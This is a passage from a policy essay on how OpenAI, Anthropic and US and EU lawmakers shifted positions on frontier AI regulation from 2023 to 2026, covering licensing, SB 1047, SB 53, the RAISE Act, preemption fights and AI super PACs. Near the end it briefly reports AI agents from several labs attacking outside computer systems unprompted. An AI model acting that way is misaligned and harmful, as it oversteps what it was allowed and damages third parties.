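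Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who had worked on the law, answered that legislators would not let American companies blackmail them. She said that if OpenAI could not meet basic requirements, its systems were not fit for the European market (The Decoder, 2023). On 26 May Altman tweeted that OpenAI "of course" had no plans to leave. OpenAI stayed, and in July 2024 it published *A Primer on the EU AI Act*, an overview of the law's deadlines and requirements.

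Altman's threat to withdraw from Europe was awkward so soon after he had asked senators for revocable licences, but it did not flatly contradict that request. He had told the Senate that licensing was not meant for the models of 2023, and the European draft might have covered those models at once. Still, the EU was closer than anywhere else to regulating his company.

### What OpenAI had asked for in 2022

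*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, June 2023) describes documents that TIME obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. According to the documents, three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022, the company sent a seven-page paper that September, and it demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features to officials on 31 March 2023.

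All of this happened before the Senate hearing, and OpenAI wrote the paper before it released ChatGPT. The documents therefore show that OpenAI wanted light treatment of its existing models before it asked for licensing of future ones, not that Altman's staff were asking Brussels for weak rules while he was asking Congress for strict ones.

In the September paper, OpenAI made four main requests:

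- **General-purpose systems.** A French draft exempted developers that explicitly excluded high-risk uses in their instructions, unless they had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. OpenAI wanted to replace that exception. A developer would keep the exemption if it excluded high-risk uses, periodically assessed possible misuse and took reasonable measures against it.
- **Generated content.** A European Parliament report would have classed a system as high-risk if it produced text that people could mistake for human work. OpenAI wanted to rely instead on a separate duty to tell people when they were dealing with AI.
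- **Updates.** The draft required a new conformity assessment, a check that a system meets the law's requirements, after any substantial modification. OpenAI wanted an exception for changes that made a system safer. If such a change turned out to do harm, the developer would have to reverse it.
- **Hiring and education.** OpenAI agreed that software used to decide whom to hire should count as high-risk. It wanted to exclude software that only drafted job descriptions or exam questions for a person to edit.

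OpenAI had a good argument against the French draft. Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, forbids customers from using its model to screen job applicants. Under the draft, Larkfield would be exempt until one of its researchers investigated and found customers doing so anyway, so it would do better not to investigate. But under OpenAI's wording, Larkfield could keep the exemption after that discovery as long as its countermeasures were "reasonable".

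Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now summarised the paper as "trust us to self-regulate". That is a little harsh, because OpenAI proposed making risk assessments and countermeasures a legal condition of the exemption. But these conditions were much lighter than the duties for high-risk systems.

### What changed in the European text

The version that Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 omitted the clause about text that could pass for human work. It also dropped earlier wording that suggested general-purpose systems were inherently high-risk. Instead, it created a category for "foundation models", whose developers would have to assess risks, prevent illegal output and disclose their use of copyrighted training data. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had supported this category. Legislators also added an exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions. Leufer thought this exemption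 "very much" met OpenAI's wishes.

"They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, another campaign group, said of OpenAI. But it is hard to tell how much of the change was OpenAI's doing, because Microsoft, Google and the American government had also argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that applied AI to high-risk uses. Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) quotes the government's warning that placing these duties on general-purpose developers would be "very burdensome" and that developers would sometimes be unable to meet them.

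The final act, which came into force in August 2024, has a separate set of duties for general-purpose models and stricter ones for those that pose "systemic risk" (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024, *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*). The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Developers of these models must notify the Commission, test for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but they do not need permission to release a model. OpenAI thus avoided the high-risk label but faced more binding duties in Europe than Congress had imposed on it in the United States.

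### Promises and reports in place of licences

The White House began with voluntary commitments, which seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, agreed to on 21 July 2023. The companies promised to have people inside and outside the company test new models before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights from theft and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Commitments about particular models applied only to those more powerful than the best then available. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on the same subjects came into force.

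These commitments resembled the testing part of Altman's plan but did not require a licence. Google and Meta, which had not asked for licences, could accept them as easily as OpenAI could. A company that broke them might embarrass itself but would not lose the right to sell its models.

On 13 September Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, held a closed meeting with technology executives and union and civil rights leaders. He asked whether the government should have a role in overseeing AI, and said afterwards that everyone had raised a hand. The question was so broad that both Altman and IBM's Krishna, whose company was campaigning against licences, could honestly agree. Blumenthal and Hawley had published their licensing framework five days earlier, but raising a hand did not commit anyone to supporting it.

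President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 went further than the commitments because part of it was compulsory. Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about the training run, the security of the weights and the results of red-team tests. This was registration rather than licensing, because officials could not block a release even if the test results were alarming. No model then on sale was known to have reached the threshold, so the order spared existing products, as Altman had wanted licensing to do. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

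Days after Biden signed the order, governments and companies met at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. A smaller group of governments agreed with the leading labs that state institutes should test new models. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute could report a problem and suggest a fix, but the labs could release the model anyway.

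Supporters of the voluntary system could reasonably say that it produced some testing within months, whereas a licensing law might have taken years. But opponents of binding rules also used the system as an argument. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), a coalition of business groups urged legislators to reject a California safety bill and mentioned that many of its members had signed the White House commitments.

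### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced that bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. The state senate approved an early version by 32 votes to 1 in May, and both houses passed the amended bill at the end of August.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million, and to some expensive modifications of those models. Its purpose was to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

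Suppose Larkfield plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations that costs $120 million. Before starting, it must secure the model against theft, make sure it can shut the model down, and write a safety plan that describes its tests. It must publish the plan, with secrets removed. Before release, it must assess whether the model could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It may not release the model if an unreasonable risk remains. It must report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. From 2026, it must hire an outside auditor every year.

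Larkfield would decide for itself whether the model was safe enough to release, and would send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance up to 30 days after the release. SB 1047 was therefore not a licensing law, since the state would not approve releases. Its strongest provision was the attorney general's power to sue, including to ask a court to order a company to stop before anyone was hurt. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, Larkfield could face a penalty of up to 10% of its computing costs ($12 million), and up to 30% ($36 million) for a later violation.

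| | Altman's request, May 2023 | SB 1047, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | A licence that an agency could withdraw | None required |
| Models covered | Those above a threshold of capability, with computing power as an easier measure | Those above 10^26 operations and $100 million |
| Safety tests | Set tests that a model must pass before deployment | Tests that the developer chooses |
| Independent audits | Yes | Yes, every year from 2026 |
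| Who could stop a release | The agency | A court, if the attorney general asked |
| New public body | A federal licensing agency | A nine-member state board, which would approve changes to the thresholds |

The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. Microsoft had proposed a similar rule in its 2023 licensing plan.

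SB 1047 would have protected small companies more than a plain compute threshold. A state agency could have changed the number of operations in the threshold starting in 2027, but the $100 million minimum training cost would have remained, adjusted for inflation. If a competitor had later repeated Larkfield's training run for $60 million, it would have been exempt. The fixed minimum would also have left a gap in the law as training became cheaper.

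### Google, Meta and Anthropic

Google told legislators that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill in California* (2024). It had also opposed a federal AI agency the year before. More than 130 start-up founders signed a letter against the bill. Wiener's supporters replied that it would not cover the vast majority of start-ups.

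Meta's objections were more specific. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reported that its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, objected to "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and to what he considered unrealistic duties for open-source developers. Meta argued that developers would stop publishing models if they feared liability for whatever other people did with them. A start-up too small for the law to cover could then lose the free models it built its products on. Meta had an obvious interest in making this argument, but the problem was real, and the $100 million minimum would not have removed it.

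In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if legislators made a long list of amendments. It wanted developers to publish safety plans but decide for themselves what to put in them. Under its proposal, the state could act before a disaster only if a company failed to produce or follow a plan, lied about it, or posed an imminent catastrophic risk. After a disaster, a court would consider the quality of the plan when deciding whether the company was liable.

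Anthropic had asked for more in 2023, when it told NTIA that the law should require outside testing. It now argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own safety policy had taken months to write, and it found many ambiguities the first time it applied the policy to a product. That is a good reason not to write detailed tests into a statute. But the letter relied on liability without proposing to make companies insure against damage they could not afford to pay for.

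Anthropic also asked legislators to remove the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office that would have reviewed developers' certifications and issued safety guidance. They removed it and replaced some, but not all, of the other provisions Anthropic disliked. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this. It judged the burden feasible for "companies like ours". It thought the federal government might in theory be best placed to handle national security risks, but feared that Congress would not act in time.

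### OpenAI's argument for federal law

OpenAI opposed the bill on the same day. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that regulation of frontier models had to come from the federal government (OpenAI (2024)). He argued that federal agencies had the knowledge needed to judge biological, chemical and nuclear risks, and that states would compete with them for a small number of experts. He also warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and weaken the country against China, and that engineers and companies might leave California.

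His preference for federal law fits OpenAI's 2023 request, in which Altman asked Congress for a national agency. The point about expertise is also serious, because a state official may not be able to see the classified information needed to judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

But Kwon did not ask Congress for the rules that Altman had requested. He named three federal bills that OpenAI supported, which would give the AI Safety Institute legal backing, give researchers access to computing resources, and pay for AI education. None was a licensing bill. Kwon wrote of "a clear set of AI policies" but did not mention licences or compulsory tests. Fifteen months earlier, Altman had told senators that a model should have to pass tests before deployment.

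Passing SB 1047 would not have prevented Congress from acting. The bill stated that it did not apply where federal law overrode it, so a later federal licensing law could have replaced it. In August 2024, the practical alternative to the bill was the companies' voluntary commitments and Biden's executive order. The Republican Party had promised in its July platform to repeal the order. Kwon cited both the commitments and the order as evidence of federal progress. He wrote that OpenAI had "signed on" to the order, which he described as including voluntary commitments. But the companies had made those commitments three months before the order, and the order's reporting requirement was mandatory.

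Kwon's other objections are less specific to state law. If safety plans and audits slow innovation, they do so whether the state or the federal government requires them. Moving out of California might not have exempted a company either, because the bill defined developers without regard to where they were based. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Kwon did object to having the attorney general and a state board enforce the bill, but he did not call any of its safety duties unreasonable.

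The federal argument explains why OpenAI might prefer regulation by Congress to regulation by California, but not why the company had stopped asking Congress to require licences or tests.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, but he rejected OpenAI's main argument. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) disagreed with those who thought California had no role in regulating national security risks from AI. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

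He objected instead to regulating models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. His objections resembled IBM's case for regulating AI by its use, and they would have applied equally to a federal licence with a compute threshold.

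The objection about small models is valid but limited, since a law can reduce one danger without covering every other. The complaint about basic functions is weaker, because SB 1047's duties concerned catastrophic harm, not the quality of a chatbot's everyday answers. The following year, California passed SB 53, a lighter law that Anthropic preferred to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

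### What Altman still supported in 2024

At a conference in Dubai in February 2024, Altman again suggested an international agency like the IAEA. In May, on the *All-In* podcast, he said he wanted such an agency to look at the most powerful AI systems and ensure reasonable safety testing, because they might soon be able to cause serious harm across borders. He suggested it could cover only models trained on computers costing more than perhaps $10 billion or $100 billion, which would exempt start-ups. He also said he was very nervous about regulators going too far.

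He said on the podcast that he preferred an agency to detailed legislation because rules written into law would be wrong within a year. This could have been a principled reason to oppose some state bills. It applies less well to SB 1047, which let developers write their own safety plans and let officials update the compute threshold.

By July 2024, Sam Altman was less committed to the nuclear model. In *The Washington Post* he argued for an American-led coalition to keep democracies ahead in AI, and wrote that an agency like the IAEA was "just one potential model" for setting international norms. He also suggested a network of the national safety institutes, or a body like the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, which coordinates the internet's names and addresses but has no power to inspect a laboratory or stop a company from releasing a product.

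## 2025: OpenAI argues against prior approval

On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the Biden executive order that OpenAI had cited in arguing against SB 1047. That week he told his staff to write a plan for American leadership in AI, and the White House invited comments. Several frontier labs replied in March.

### A voluntary partnership in place of state law

In its submission of 13 March 2025, OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership between AI developers and the federal government. A developer could give a federal office, perhaps a redesigned AI Safety Institute, access to its models so that officials could check them for national security risks. In return, the developer would get relief from state laws on frontier models through federal preemption. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills before state legislatures that year and argued that complying with such laws would hold back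 American companies but not Chinese ones.

Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, joined the partnership and federal testers found that its new model could help someone build a weapon. The testers could warn Larkfield but could not stop the release, and states would have lost the power to stop it. Under Altman's 2023 plan, a federal agency could have refused the licence. OpenAI still wanted the federal government to be in charge, as it had in 2023 and 2024, but no longer asked for it to have the final say over a release.

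Google also asked the White House for preemption of state laws on frontier models, but Anthropic did not. Anthropic wanted the government to build up its ability to test American and foreign models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and to tighten controls on exports of advanced chips. None of the three companies asked for licences. Microsoft, which had published a detailed licensing plan in May 2023, made clear at a Senate hearing in May 2025 that it had changed its mind.

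### Altman returns to the Senate

On 8 May 2025 Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas. The other witnesses were Brad Smith of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave. The official transcript, *Winning the AI Race* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025), shows that Altman's position had changed considerably in two years.

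| | May 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Government approval | An agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke the licence | A heavy-handed system of prior approval would be "disastrous" |
| Safety standards | A model should have to pass set tests before deployment | Industry should work out standards first, and government may then adopt them |
| Outside testing | The law should require independent audits | Outside testing is valuable, in answer to a question about voluntary tests |
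| China | Falling behind is one danger of regulating badly | Staying ahead is a main reason to keep rules light |
| Artificial general intelligence | It might take a long time | OpenAI expects to reach it during Trump's term |

The word "disastrous" came in answer to a loaded question from Cruz, who asked how harmful it would be for America to follow the EU and create a "heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". He had just described SB 1047 as a "California DMV for AI model registration" that had been "overwhelmingly defeated". In fact, the legislature had passed the bill and Governor Newsom had vetoed it. Neither SB 1047 nor the EU's AI Act required permission to release a general-purpose model. The system Cruz described was closer to the one Altman had recommended to the Senate in 2023 than to either of those measures.

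Altman explained his answer by saying that a developer needs computing power, algorithms and data. He said America would lose its lead if it restricted any of these more tightly than other countries did, and that people would turn to a better foreign product. This is an argument against limits on training data or on building data centres. It hardly applies to testing a finished model for dangerous abilities, which was the purpose of the licence proposed in 2023.

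Altman gave a more relevant reason to Eric Schmitt, a Republican from Missouri. He said OpenAI's staff had an "in joke" about announcing a great new product that was not available in the EU, because of the long process required before a model could be released there. He said users would suffer if they were always some months behind. Delay is a real drawback of any approval system, but it was just as foreseeable in 2023, when Altman compared licensing with the approval of drugs and aircraft.

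Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether Altman thought self-regulation was enough. "No," Altman replied. "I think some policy is good." But he said that "as I have learned more about how the world works" he had become more afraid of policy going too far. This was the closest he came to explaining his change of position. He then said that airline passengers do not think about doing their own safety testing. They don't need to because the government certifies aircraft before airlines can sell seats on them, so the example supports licensing more than light regulation.

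Altman had dropped his 2023 request for a licence without saying so. He mentioned his 2023 appearance only to recall how new ChatGPT had been, and no senator brought up the licence. He never distinguished the "heavy handed" process he rejected from a licence for a few extremely capable models, though a sympathetic reader could say that he was rejecting only the former. He said he wanted "one Federal framework that is light touch". He also agreed with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, that regulation should depend on risk, after she had described a bill on the riskiest applications of AI. That was closer to IBM's position in 2023 than to his own.

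OpenAI's change of position is hard to explain as a mere narrowing, because by 2025 Altman expected the models he had wanted licensed to arrive in less than four years. In 2023 he told Senator Hirono that licensing was for models approaching artificial general intelligence, not for those then available. In his written statement of 2025, he said OpenAI was "now confident" of reaching that milestone during Trump's time in office.

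Altman still believed AI could be dangerous. At the TED conference in April 2025, according to a transcript in The Singju Post, he said there would be very powerful models that people could misuse "in big ways". He mentioned biological terrorism, cyberattacks and self-improving models that might escape human control. He said his view of where the risks lay had "evolved", but these are much the same dangers he had wanted an agency to test for.

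Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, asked each witness whether the country needed NIST, the federal standards institute, to set standards. The other three said yes. Altman said, "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful." Cantwell's examples of standards included the technical protocols that let computers share web pages, so Altman was not necessarily rejecting safety standards. He said he was "nervous about standards being set too early". That was a reasonable worry, and it had applied just as much in 2023, when he wanted models to pass specified tests.

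His written answers after the hearing were more positive about NIST. He suggested that it could improve the science of measuring what models can do and help reconcile different countries' rules. He called OpenAI's work with the AI Safety Institute "a good model" of voluntary partnership.

The 2025 hearing was about China, which had been a minor topic in 2023, so the committee chose the emphasis on China as much as Altman did. He said American models were the best in the world, but that their lead was "not a huge amount of time". He called DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap and capable open model had alarmed investors that January, "not a huge deal". OpenAI had told the White House that American developers needed to train on copyrighted works because Chinese developers would do so anyway. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, asked Altman in writing whether he wanted America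 to treat intellectual property more as China does. He replied that existing American law, including fair use, served the country well.

Smith reversed his position as much as Altman did. He told Cruz that the country must be "very careful not to have these preapproval requirements", including at the state level, because they would slow innovation. At the end of the hearing, though, Smith said the federal government should be able to lead on "product safety and pre-release reviews".

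Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, described "a notable shift in posture" among some of the industry's leaders. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, noted that Altman had mentioned safety dozens of times in 2023 and found a "notable absence" of it in 2025. That is slightly unfair, since Altman wrote in his statement that AI would not reach its potential unless it was safe. But he presented safety as work OpenAI was already doing and did not ask Congress to require it.

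### The attempt to stop state AI laws

Cruz ended the hearing by asking whether the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period" during which states could not issue comprehensive AI regulation, or some other form of preemption. Altman was not sure what a learning period meant, but said that one light-touch federal approach "sounds great to me". He had already told Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, that complying with 50 different sets of rules would be "quite bad". Intrator added that a company might spend enormous sums on a data centre and then be unable to use it fully because of the laws of the state it was in.

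On 22 May House Republicans passed a large tax and spending bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. In the Senate, Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money for broadband, so a state could keep its AI laws only by giving up the money. Technology trade groups and venture capital investors supported the ban. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed it in *The New York Times*, arguing that AI was changing too fast for a ten-year freeze and that Congress should instead require developers to be open about their safety testing. State attorneys general from both parties and a group of Republican governors also objected.

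Congress had not written a national rule, which weakened the case for having a single one. The ban would have replaced a patchwork of state laws with very little. Blackburn also worried about the ban's effect on laws that protect children and musicians, including a Tennessee law against imitating a singer's voice with AI. She negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, then abandoned it and proposed removing the ban entirely. The Senate agreed on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, with Cruz voting in favour.

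Supporters tried that autumn to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. This attempt also failed, and the news site NOTUS attributed both defeats to bipartisan opposition.

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against what the administration considered excessive state regulation of AI. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it found most burdensome. States with such laws could lose some broadband funding. The order also called for a proposal asking Congress to create a national framework that would override state laws, except on some subjects, such as child safety. A president cannot repeal a state's law, so those laws remained in force unless a court or Congress acted against them.

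### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

By then California had passed the most important of these laws. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

If Larkfield grew to that size, it would have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a summary of its assessment of those risks with each new frontier model. It would have to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. A violation could cost Larkfield up to $1 million, a small sum beside $500 million in revenue. Larkfield would not need government permission to release a model, and it would not have to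 get an outside auditor to check its plan.

OpenAI did not support the bill while legislators were considering it. In August 2025 Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, sent Newsom a letter that did not mention SB 53. He urged California to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI already had such an agreement, so his proposal would have spared it most new duties under state law. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in early September, before the legislature passed it.

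After Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI welcomed it as a path towards consistency with federal policy. The law contains a limited version of Lehane's idea, since California may accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents.

New York's RAISE Act began as a stronger measure. Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the State Assembly and a former engineer at the data company Palantir, wrote it with State Senator Andrew Gounardes. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing frontier models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to SB 53 before she signed it in December, days after Trump's order. Under the agreed terms, large developers must publish their safety plans and report incidents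 within 72 hours. The maximum penalty fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Unlike California, New York also created a small office to oversee frontier developers.

Before the two laws passed, OpenAI had asked the White House to shield developers from state laws of this kind. After Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Lehane said OpenAI still preferred a national standard but called the combination of the New York and California laws a big step in the right direction. Lehane later wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (September 2026) that OpenAI "has supported" both laws. For SB 53, that describes the company's position after the signing better than its position before.

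### Leading the Future

Supporters of overriding state laws also took their case to voters. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate their spending with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that the network wanted light regulation and a single national rulebook. NOTUS called the phrase "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing AI laws.

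The largest donors had been on opposite sides in 2023. Marc Andreessen, who had accused AI executives of seeking a government-protected cartel, and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors. Brockman had helped write OpenAI's May 2023 proposal for an international agency that could restrict the release of models.

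The network said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, according to an article posted by the office of Rep. Lieu, who had co-hosted Altman's dinner in the Capitol. The article compared the network's methods with those of Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies. Fairshake spent about $200 million on the 2024 elections, backing candidates friendly to the industry in both parties, and Congress then passed a law the industry wanted.

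Leading the Future chose Bores, who was running for Congress in New York's 12th District, as its first target. NOTUS reported that the network advertised against him because he supported AI regulation. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat him. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million to help him. Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher in June 2026.

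This was a victory for Leading the Future only in a narrow sense. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and after winning he promised to pursue the same regulation as Bores, according to Fortune (2026). Unlike Bores, he also supported a moratorium on new data centres, according to an article republished by the advocacy group Encode AI. On election night the network did not mention Bores by name and said it supported "strong and smart guardrails" on AI. Still, other legislators could see that writing an AI safety law might bring millions of dollars of hostile advertising, and that threat could influence them regardless of who won this primary.

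In other races the network mostly promoted candidates it liked. In the spring it pledged $1.5 million to three Republicans in contested primaries in Georgia, Montana and Iowa, Fox News reported. All three were running for seats that Republicans were expected to keep, so the primary winners would probably reach Congress. By the end of June the network had spent more than $24 million on primaries.

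Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reported that AI super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash from voters in both parties. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis, reported that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future had also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group alleged broke federal rules on disclosing campaign spending.

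The network spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank.

The South Carolina result does not show that the money backfired. Democrats won control of Congress that night, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributed some of their success to anger over data centres, so Graham might have lost anyway. A list of winners would not prove much either, because many of the races were safe. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that candidates backed by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs won all their safe races, but that most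 of the money the super PACs spent on competitive races went to losers. Her totals combine the two industries, and cryptocurrency spent roughly twice as much as AI, so they are only a rough guide to how Leading the Future did. But there is no sign that Leading the Future gained the influence in Congress that Fairshake had appeared to win two years earlier.

OpenAI maintained that the Brockmans gave as private individuals and that the company did not fund the network. A company does not control how its executives spend their own money, but the network's main aim, a light federal rule that overrides state law, was what OpenAI had requested from the White House in March 2025. And while OpenAI was praising the RAISE Act, its president was helping to pay for a campaign against the man who wrote it. In October 2026, a few weeks before the vote, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly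 not working. He was criticizing the spending's results, which is easier than criticizing its purpose when a colleague is among the biggest donors.

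## 2026: the companies ask for binding rules again

In May 2025 Altman told the Senate he had become more afraid of policy going too far. In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory safety rules, and within days the heads of the four largest frontier labs agreed that AI was advancing too fast. OpenAI had come to this position gradually, and it still did not clearly ask for the licence Altman had wanted in 2023. Anthropic, which had not asked for licences in 2023, now wanted the government to be able to stop a release.

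### OpenAI's June blueprint

The change began on 3 June with OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). It proposed a national framework based on existing state laws, a stronger CAISI as the federal government's main institution for frontier safety, and a wider plan to prepare the government for the dangers. The state laws were California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a new Illinois law, SB 315, which requires independent checks of what developers disclose.

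Lehane (2026) explained the plan on 15 July in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. CAISI would lead the testing of the most advanced models. Their developers would have to undergo independent audits, report incidents, meet strong security standards and protect whistleblowers. He wrote that democratic governments should make the critical decisions, "not solely" frontier labs.

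These duties would be compulsory, which makes the plan stricter than the voluntary partnership OpenAI proposed in March 2025. But Lehane did not say what would happen after a bad test result. If CAISI could only evaluate models, then, as under the 2025 plan, it could warn a developer but not stop a release. Lehane did write that CAISI could help prevent harm, and a company would find it hard to ignore a public warning from a federal laboratory. Still, the power to warn is much weaker than the power to refuse or withdraw a licence, which the agency Altman described in 2023 would have had.

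OpenAI had also changed its approach to the states. In 2025 it wanted the federal government to shield developers from state laws on frontier models. Now Lehane encouraged states to copy one another's laws until they amounted to a national standard that Congress could later adopt, an approach he called "reverse federalism". But he warned against a patchwork of state laws, and said states should leave highly technical reviews and major national security risks to federal experts, as OpenAI had argued when it opposed SB 1047.

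Under this division of work, states would require documents and audits and leave the most important tests to the federal government, whose review was still voluntary under the June executive order. Until Congress acted, no public body would have both the expertise to judge a dangerous model and the power to stop it.

OpenAI's international proposals were also mixed. In June it wanted an international body that could slow AI development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. After the heads of the leading labs met government leaders at the G7 summit, Altman proposed a "US-led international forum" in the *Financial Times*. It would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that followed the rules. Access to American AI would be the reward for joining, much as researchers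 had suggested in 2023 and 2024. China would be less likely to join a forum led by the US than a body like the IAEA.

### Anthropic asks for a power to block releases

In June, Dario Amodei also published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which proposed that a qualified third party test every model above a compute threshold. The testers would look for four dangers: help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could "block or deter" the model's deployment. Developers would also have to protect their model weights from theft and promptly report serious incidents.

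Amodei said he had not asked for this sooner because it was unclear in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take or how to test for them. A detailed law might then have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. He said this had happened with Anthropic's own voluntary policy, where requirements of little value could take up 95% of the compliance effort. The company had therefore supported laws that required openness. He thought the risks had since become clear enough for binding rules, and cited Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had alarmed the cybersecurity industry.

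He modelled the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration. Either a government agency or private organisations authorised and inspected by the government could run the tests. Private testers would ease the shortage of expert officials that had worried critics of licensing in 2023, but a tester that depends on developers for business has a reason to be lenient. The government inspections are meant to prevent such leniency. The FAA's reliance on Boeing's own employees to help certify the 737 MAX shows how such a system can fail.

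A power to block differs from a licence when the government is slow to act. Suppose the testers submit their report on a model from Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, and the government does not respond. Under a licensing law, Larkfield would have to wait for approval. Under a power to block, it might be free to release the model the next day. A slow agency would therefore hurt the company under licensing, but could endanger the public under a power to block. Amodei did not specify which default he wanted. Either way an official could refuse, so his plan is much closer to licensing than to the registration Anthropic had requested in 2023.

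He wanted to limit this power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He also thought stronger measures might be needed, perhaps soon, if the most powerful systems came to resemble nuclear materials more than aeroplanes.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that these ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. It predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance, or was using frightening scenarios as marketing. Critics had accused OpenAI of both in 2023.

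### September: from Congress to the Security Council

That summer, AI agents from several labs attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. The most serious incident involved OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face.

On 9 September Lehane announced that OpenAI wanted "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. He cited the recent jump in AI's abilities and early evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that violate what people intended. If a model broke into another organisation's systems during testing, its developer would have to promptly notify the victim in writing, a rule that OpenAI could expect to apply to itself after the summer's incidents.

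Lehane also endorsed four California bills that had passed the legislature and were awaiting Governor Newsom's decision:

- **SB 813** would set up a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks.
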